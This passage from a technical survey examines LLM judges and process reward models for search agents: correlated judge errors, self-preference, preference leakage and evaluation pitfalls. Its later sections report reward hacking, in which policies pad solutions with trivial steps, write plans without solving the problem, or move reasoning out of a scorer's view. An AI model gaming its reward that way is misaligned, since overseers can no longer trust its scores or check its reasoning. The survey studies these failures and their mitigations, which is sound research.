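The design effect from the section on measures of agreement also applies here, with judges in place of steps. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

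Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

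The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. On the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten small judges.

The correlation of 0.56 may also be too high, because when a reference label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and the measured correlation would be 0.46 even though the judges' real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation for the small judges, but those judges' own frequent errors would hide the effect. Their pairs came from RewardBench 2, a test set that Kohli avoided because language models had supplied some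 of its reference labels. Kohli's older models still had a correlation of 0.44 on the original RewardBench, so the shared errors probably aren't just a result of faulty labels in RewardBench 2.

Written rubrics don't prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with cheaper judges called decision models, and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors. Moving to each vendor's higher-tier model did not change this. The paper lists several possible causes, including conventions that the rubric leaves unstated and a tendency to avoid awarding the top level, but its data can't separate them. Unstated conventions would be a problem for step scores too. For example, *PRO-Step*'s rubric doesn't specify whether a sensible new search that finds nothing is good or bad, so two models could agree on the interpretation that the rubric's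 writers didn't intend.

### Higher scores for similar models

When a judge model makes the same error as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

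Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the accuracy of the graded model, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

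These results don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem. Goel and colleagues also leave the scoring of individual steps to future work. A model that scores searches can often read the retrieved documents, and sometimes the reference answer, so it relies less on memory than these judges did. The link between similarity and higher scores should therefore be weaker for searches than for questions answered from memory.

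Similarity may also limit what one model can learn from another's labels. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. PRM projects usually train a small student on a large teacher's labels, so this is only weak evidence that a teacher from another family would do better.

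### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because of how that model learned to write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on text from the judge or a related model. They call these models students, but "trainee" is clearer here because the models write answers and don't score anything.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction tuning, so that the copies would not already have learned from other models' answers. The fine-tuned models answered 500 questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged which of two fine-tuned models had answered better.

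The preference leakage score compares a trainee's results under two judges, its own (the model that wrote its training data) and the other trainee's:

excess = (win rate with own judge − average win rate with the two judges) ÷ average win rate with the two judges

preference leakage score = average of the two trainees' excesses

Suppose GPT-4o's trainee beats Gemini's trainee on 60% of questions when GPT-4o judges and on 40% when Gemini judges. GPT-4o's trainee has an average win rate of 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 10 points higher, so its excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Gemini's trainee has the same excess, so the score is 20%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the trainees should move the win rate in the same direction under both judges and mostly not affect the score.

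| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B trainees | Qwen-2.5-14B trainees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These figures are averages over the two benchmarks. For evenly matched trainees, 27.9% would mean that each wins about 64% of the time with its own judge and 36% with the other judge.

The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly. If the two models prefer the same style, each will favour both trainees about equally, and the score will be close to zero however biased they are by human standards. A high score also doesn't show which of the two judges is biased, since the score uses no human labels.

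Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data, using only the Mistral trainees of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between data source and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source is itself a trainee of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The source is itself a trainee of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
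| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges for the 8.9% score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges for the 2.8% score. The drop may be partly due to the age of the last two models, because a weaker judge makes more random choices, which moves every win rate towards 50% and lowers the score. The result also comes from a single pair of trainees, so it can't establish how much a shared family matters in general.

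The judges seem to respond to style without being able to identify its source. When asked to identify their own trainees' answers, they did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The answers did carry traces of their source, since a small trained classifier could tell the three trainees apart 82% of the time. In a later test of GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

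All these experiments judged whole answers, not steps. Leakage was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for writing and other questions without a single right answer. A search query is too short to show much style, and its usefulness can be checked against its results. Leakage is therefore likely to be weaker for queries than for the agent's written thoughts, which a scorer might call "specific" or "insightful" because they sound familiar.

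The form of training also matters. When the large models only chose the better of two responses, and the trainees learned from those choices by preference optimisation, the score was 5.2% instead of 23.6%. A policy that learns only from step scores is closer to this case, because it isn't trained to imitate the scorer's text. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was highest for the smallest trainees.

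### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it.

A strong model may also rate its own answers higher because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this with tasks that have checkable answers. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was for answers that were better. Self-preference was still harmful when the judge's own answer was wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they gave one, they were more likely to rate it above a correct answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests confused self-preference with answer quality, and that the bias figures from later tests still don't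 separate the two.

Much of the harmful favouritism could simply be the most extreme form of shared error, where the writer and the judge are the same model. A model that has learned a false claim will write it and then approve it as a judge, whether or not it recognises its own style or prefers its own output.

### One family in every role

SmartSearch shows how these effects could combine in step scoring. Wen and colleagues used Qwen models in every role and trained both the policy and the student from the same small model. If that model has not learned that there are two prominent Kevin McCarthys, the policy may leave "actor" out of its query and the student may fail to detect that the biography is of the wrong man. Both models that score queries receive the retrieved text and the reference answer, which makes this less likely. But whether a query was necessary is more a matter of judgement,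 and a weakness the models share could easily affect that part of the score.

Preference leakage is also possible. The student scorer rewrites poor queries in a way it learned from its teacher, Qwen3-32B, and the policy then trains on trajectories that contain the rewritten queries. The policy therefore learns from the scorer's text as well as its scores. If the scorer favours a certain kind of query, it may receive and approve more of them. A query that returns the wrong person should still fail, whatever its style.

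The final evaluation is exposed to the same errors. Wen and colleagues report that their agent beats the others on "Search Quality", the share of questions that the agent either answers correctly using only queries scored 1, or answers wrongly after making some queries scored 1. If the student supplied those scores, its mistakes affect both the training and the result. The agent's answers are better evidence because their F1 is calculated from known answers, without any model's opinion. The average F1 was 47.2, compared with 39.5 for the best competing method. The human check on 100 trajectories is also independent of the Qwen family, provided that the annotators didn't see the models' scores first.

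In *SRR-Judge*, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the steps of four agents, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, so self-preference could have directly biased the training labels. The student, which began as QwQ-32B, later rated the steps of a QwQ-32B agent. Comparing each scorer's ratings with human ratings, separately for each agent, would show whether the scorers favoured related agents.

### Which checks help

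An auditor from another family should help more against favouritism than against shared mistakes. In Li and colleagues' tests, leakage was much lower when the judge was only from the same family as the model that wrote the training data. Kohli found error correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. For two scorers that are each 90% accurate, a fall from 0.44 to 0.39 would reduce the share of steps that both get wrong from 5.0% to 4.5%. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *PRO-Step*'s use of Claude to audit QwQ-32B is therefore sensible, but the 81% agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from models made by different companies.

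Mixing strong and weak judges adds more independence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, partly because the weaker models made so many errors. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench 2 and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons. But on RewardBench 2, the three frontier models from different companies scored higher without the small judges, at 93.3%.

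Other evidence on panels is mixed. Kohli cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that a panel of smaller, diverse models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. In Kohli's own tests, the best single judge matched the panel of nine on one set of sentence comparisons (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on another (84.2% against 77.7%). That comparison favours the single judge, because identifying the best one requires the correct labels. Still, weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which also requires those labels, barely improved the panel.

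Treating every vote as separate evidence can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was significant when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent but not when they counted the 100 pairs. A PRM project with several scorers should count steps, or preferably trajectories, rather than votes when calculating a margin of error.

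*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* finds that longer reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. In Kohli's panel, however, asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy by almost three points.

Human labels are the most direct check. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count for 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate favours people because it draws labels at random from the 100 for each item, which leaves out any habits that individual annotators share or repeat across items. Annotators who learn one rubric from the same researchers will share some errors. They also need to label without seeing the verifier's verdict. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, annotators agreed with the verifier far more after seeing its verdict, so labels collected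 that way can't show how independent the two are.

Even a small human-labelled set can help correct a known bias. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge pairs in which one response came from a model related to it. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set reduced this gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. The gap was 18.3 when they instead prompted GPT-4 to avoid the bias, and 18.7 when they paraphrased the responses.

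Shared errors are in the steps on which the models agree, so a project will miss them if it sends people only the steps on which the models disagree, as many naturally would. If people labelled a random 300 of the steps on which the models agree and found 9% of the models' labels wrong, as in Kohli's unanimous cases, the margin of error would be about 3 points, or more if several steps came from the same trajectory. That is precise enough to distinguish a panel with many shared errors from one that is almost always right when its models agree.

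## What happens when an agent is trained against the scores

An agent that learns from step scores also learns from the scorer's mistakes. If some kinds of bad step reliably get high scores, training makes those steps more common, and the scorer's initially good agreement with human annotators may be much lower by the end. The harm depends partly on how the scores enter the reward.

### SmartSearch's reward

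In the last stage of SmartSearch's training, reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues use their query scores to adjust the outcome reward:

correct answer: reward = 1 − g × bad queries, but never below a floor

wrong answer: reward = g × good queries, but never above a ceiling

The agent gets a separate bonus for correct formatting. Wen and colleagues don't publish g, the floor or the ceiling, so suppose g is 0.2, the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.4. One agent finds the cast of *An Annapolis Story*, looks up the wrong Kevin McCarthy, then adds "actor" to its query and answers correctly. It earns 0.8 because it made one bad query. Another agent gives up after finding the wrong McCarthy and earns 0.2 for its one good query.

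With these values, the caps ensure that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Without caps, a correct answer after four bad queries would earn 0.2 and a wrong answer after four good ones would earn 0.8, so training would favour good queries over correct answers. With caps, the two earn 0.6 and 0.4. Setting g below 0.1 would also work without caps, because the agent can search at most five times per attempt in training, which is too few for a wrong answer to out-earn a correct one.

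The caps give much less protection when every attempt at a question fails. Suppose eight well-formatted attempts all fail, four with one good query and four with two. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, which GRPO rescales to −1 and +1 using the group's average and spread. If g were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the rescaled rewards would be the same. The query scores alone determine which of these attempts training reinforces. This lets the agent learn from failures, but it also gives the scorer's errors their full effect. Groups in which every attempt fails may be common, because this stage uses only questions that remained unsolved after four attempts.

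### How much the scores helped

When SmartSearch rewrote poor queries during training, process rewards in the final stage raised its average F1 over four question sets from 45.1 to 47.2. Without the rewriting, the gain was smaller, from 44.7 to 45.9.

More than half of the 2.1-point gain comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, where F1 rose by 4.5 points. F1 rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points on the other three sets, so a gain of about one point is better supported than two.

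Using the slower teacher as the scorer instead of the student added less than one further point, although the teacher disagreed with human annotators about half as often. Perhaps many of the student's extra errors were random and partly cancelled out over the training run.

*PRO-Step* uses its PRM to build preference pairs. It explores a tree of possible steps and compares alternatives from the same point:

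value of a step = average value of what followed + weight × PRM label

Suppose one search has an average value of 0.5 but the PRM labels it bad (0), and another has an average value of 0.3 and a good label (1). If the PRM label has a weight of 0, the first search is preferred. If the weight is 0.3, the second is preferred because it scores 0.6 and the first scores 0.5. A filter then drops pairs in which the preferred step didn't lead to a clearly better answer, so it would probably remove this pair from training before the agent could learn the reversed preference.

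The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference for each weight:

| PRM weight | HotpotQA | PopQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no PRM) | 36.8 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 12.3 | 32.7 |
| 0.3 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 35.0 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 33.6 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| 1.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 33.4 |

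The dip at 0.5 is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Scores fell on all five test sets, by nearly 4 points on HotpotQA and PopQA, which have 7,405 and 14,267 questions. But the researchers report only one agent per weight, so the cause could be the weight or variation between training runs. If too much weight on the PRM were harmful, a weight of 1.0 should have done at least as badly as 0.5, but it did better. Variation between runs therefore seems the more likely cause.

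If so, the gain from the PRM is also uncertain, because at 1.8 points it is smaller than the dip. The researchers also seem to have picked the weight of 0.3 using the same test sets. The three agents trained with the PRM average 33.1, only 0.4 points above the agent trained without it. Training several agents at each weight would show whether the gain is real.

### Why agreement can fall during training

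An audit before training covers the steps that the policy makes at that time. Suppose the scorer recognises good steps and most bad ones, but approves one kind of bad step that looks convincing. Training reduces the steps it rejects, and some of their replacements are of the convincing kind:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good steps, approved | 70% | 75% |
| Bad steps, rejected | 25% | 5% |
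| Bad steps, approved | 5% | 20% |
| Total approved | 75% | 95% |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 80% |

The scorer itself hasn't changed. Its approval rate rose by 20 points, while the share of good steps rose by only 5.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, observed something similar in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM learned from Monte Carlo estimates based on 10,000 trajectories. Late in training, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too.

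When a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, researchers call it reward hacking. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek classed PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. The paper also cites that report on the risk of reward hacking. Later experiments have shown more precisely how reward hacking happens.

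### Combining the step scores

Some policies learn to change the number of steps instead of improving them. Rahman and colleagues found that solutions grew longer when the average step score was part of the reward. A solution with one bad step in four averages 0.75, but adding six trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.9. Other reward rules led policies to put everything into one step, which Gadetsky and colleagues saw with their unsupervised PRM. In their experiments, the PRM trained on human labels gave high scores to empty or nonsensical answers.

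Cheng and colleagues blame much of the problem on adding up the scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. They propose using the minimum instead:

sum: credit = this step's score + all later scores

minimum: credit = the lowest score from this step onwards, or 0 for steps after the worst one

Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.6 and 0.5, then two wrong steps that score −0.8 and −0.1. With the sum, the first step gets a credit of 0.2, so training encourages it even though the solution fails. With the minimum, the first three steps get −0.8 and the last gets 0.

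In their experiments on mathematics, summing the step scores taught the policy to write plans without solving the problem, and training collapsed near the start. With a soft version of the minimum instead, the policy did about as well as one trained on final answers, in 30% as many training steps. Their PRM was trained on PRM800K's human labels, so human labelling alone didn't prevent reward hacking. The best results came from adding about 10% final-answer rewards.

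Final-answer rewards can also fail. Cheng and colleagues found that long, repetitive solutions could make training collapse within five updates if the answer checker marked them correct.

The minimum suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a solution. It suits search less well, because an agent that recovers from a poor query would still get that query's score for the whole trajectory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, instead tie each search step's reward to the final answer:

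step reward = step score + outcome reward − 1

A step that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 if the answer is correct and −0.2 if it is wrong. A small search agent trained with this rule answered an average of 49.1% of questions correctly across three question sets. Adding all the step scores to the outcome reward gave 44.6%, and using the raw step scores gave 38.4%.

Training an agent with a poor step scorer can give worse results than using no step scorer. When Xu and colleagues used three existing models to score the steps of a 7-billion-parameter agent, it answered 32.6% to 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 37.6% for one trained only on outcomes. One cause was that the general-purpose models often failed to return a usable score. With a scorer that Xu and colleagues trained themselves, the agent answered 40.0% correctly.

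A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict these differences well. Xu and colleagues' scorer was right on 61.3% of their benchmark and Qwen3-8B on 59.0%, but 3-billion-parameter agents trained with the two scorers reached 37.5% and 32.9%, respectively.

Unlike SmartSearch's rule, theirs never gives a positive reward to a step in a failed search. Neither project tested this difference on its own, so it is unclear which rule is better for search agents.

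### Judging an agent by the scorer that trained it

An agent trained against a scorer should score well with that scorer, whether or not its steps have improved. Wen and colleagues never name the scorer behind SmartSearch's "Search Quality" measure, so the measure may have this problem.

Another fault of the measure is that it gives full credit to a wrong answer if at least one query was good, but no credit to a correct answer if one query was bad. An agent that always made one good query and then answered wrongly would score 100%.

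*PRO-Step* reports a similar measure, the share of correct answers that followed at least one flawed step. It was 26.8% for the agent trained with the PRM and 40.3% for the same method without it. QwQ-32B judged the steps using the same rubric it had used to label the PRM's training data. The agents' identities were hidden, but the judgments could still be biased towards steps that matched QwQ-32B's earlier labels. Such a bias can't explain all the differences, because the lowest rate, 21.6%, belonged to ReasonRAG, which did not train on this PRM.

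Training statistics can mislead in the same way. *PRO-Step* used a model to rewrite failed trajectories using the PRM's comments and added the results to the training pairs. The agent's accuracy at picking the preferred step in training rose from 81% to 91%, but its exact-match score on real questions fell from 34.5 to 23.8. The paper attributes the drop to the rewritten steps, which discussed PRM comments that the agent never receives in use.

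Final answers are a safer test than step scores because no step scorer could have inflated the result. On two sets of open-web questions, SmartSearch had an average F1 of 23.9, compared with 19.2 for the best competitor tested, although SmartSearch had trained only on Wikipedia. This doesn't prove that its queries are better.

### Updating the scorer

Developers can keep the policy close to the one whose steps trained the PRM, or retrain the PRM as the policy changes. Choudhury did both in each of three rounds, training a new PRM on the latest policy's trajectories and penalizing the next policy for moving too far from the last. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%.

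Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, update the scorer continuously by using one model as both search agent and evaluator. After each search, the model tries to answer the original question from what it has found so far, and a program compares that answer with the reference:

step reward = weight × (answer score after the search − answer score before it)

Suppose the answer scores 0 before any search and 0.5, 0.5 and 1 after the first, second and third searches. With a weight of 0.5, the reward for each search is half the change in score, which gives 0.25, 0 and 0.25. The total depends only on the first and last scores, so the agent gains nothing by adding useless searches. The model also trains on these intermediate answers, which keeps its evaluations suited to how it currently searches.

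The table averages the F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues report for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

| Evaluator | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained together with the agent | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | 48.1 |
| Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, fixed | 47.8 to 47.9 |
| The agent itself, without training as an evaluator | 47.5 |
| Trained together, but with no step rewards | 48.4 |
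| No evaluator training and no step rewards | 48.4 |

None of the fixed evaluators did better on average than using no step rewards. Training the agent to evaluate didn't help by itself either, so the full method's gain seems to need both parts. The size of that gain is less certain, because the method's F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is 58.1 in the main results but 59.7 in this comparison. Using the lower figure would reduce its average to 49.8, which is still the highest in the table.

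### Adding human evidence

Retraining on automatic labels can't correct errors in those labels. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge a record of how a person did the same task. Its agents search large images by zooming in on regions. An annotator answered 1,104 questions while software recorded the mouse movements and zooms, and the researchers turned each recording into a short list of the regions the annotator inspected and what they found there. The judge, a fixed model, scores the agent's search by comparing it with this list. The reward is that score if the agent's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

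| What guided the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 34.0% |
| Judge with a rubric | 36.4% |
| Judge with a search path written by a teacher model | 39.9% |
| Judge with the matching human trace | 44.3% |
| Judge with a human trace from another question | 28.6% |

The teacher wrote its path knowing the answer, so the path went straight to the target. Human traces include sensible wrong turns, which Chen and colleagues argue help the judge tell exploration from wasted effort. Traces with such wrong turns could also reduce the hindsight problem in text search.

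One person made all the traces in about 28 hours, so the agents may have learned that person's habits. The benefit also depends on the agent's earlier training. With a better starting model, the advantage over final-answer rewards fell from 10.3 points to 5.9.

Chen and colleagues also claim that training with final-answer rewards makes searching worse. On the hardest test set, this training raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the judged quality of the searches behind correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. But those accuracies are consistent with a test of 106 questions, so the quality comparison would be between searches behind about seven correct answers and about nine.

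The human traces date from before training, so they can't show whether the judge is making new mistakes as the agent changes. Checking that requires fresh labels, and none of these projects report collecting any while the policy trained. *Let's Verify Step by Step* came closest by collecting labels in rounds and targeting solutions that its current PRM overrated, but it tested the PRM by using it to select answers, not by training a policy against it.

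Detecting a decline in the scorer's reliability needn't take many fresh labels. In the invented example above, 93% of approved steps were good before training and 79% afterwards. If people labelled 100 approved steps at each point, each from a different trajectory, the margin of error on that 14-point difference would be about 9 points, which is small enough to detect the decline. The new labels could also help to retrain the scorer.

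### Reasoning that the agent doesn't write down

A step scorer has access only to what the agent writes and what its tools return. If the agent does some of its reasoning internally, the scorer can't check that part, however accurate its labels are. If the agent puts a whole solution into one step, the scorer also has fewer places to mark an error.

Training may encourage agents to write down less of their reasoning. QwQ-32B labelled 74% of *PRO-Step*'s separate reasoning steps bad, so an agent would usually score better by avoiding them. In the preference pairs, these separate steps made up 4.2% of the rejected steps but only 0.4% of the preferred ones. The agent can still write its thoughts before a search or an answer, so it may only have moved its reasoning there. But if it stopped writing some of its reasoning down, its step scores could improve even if the reasoning had not.
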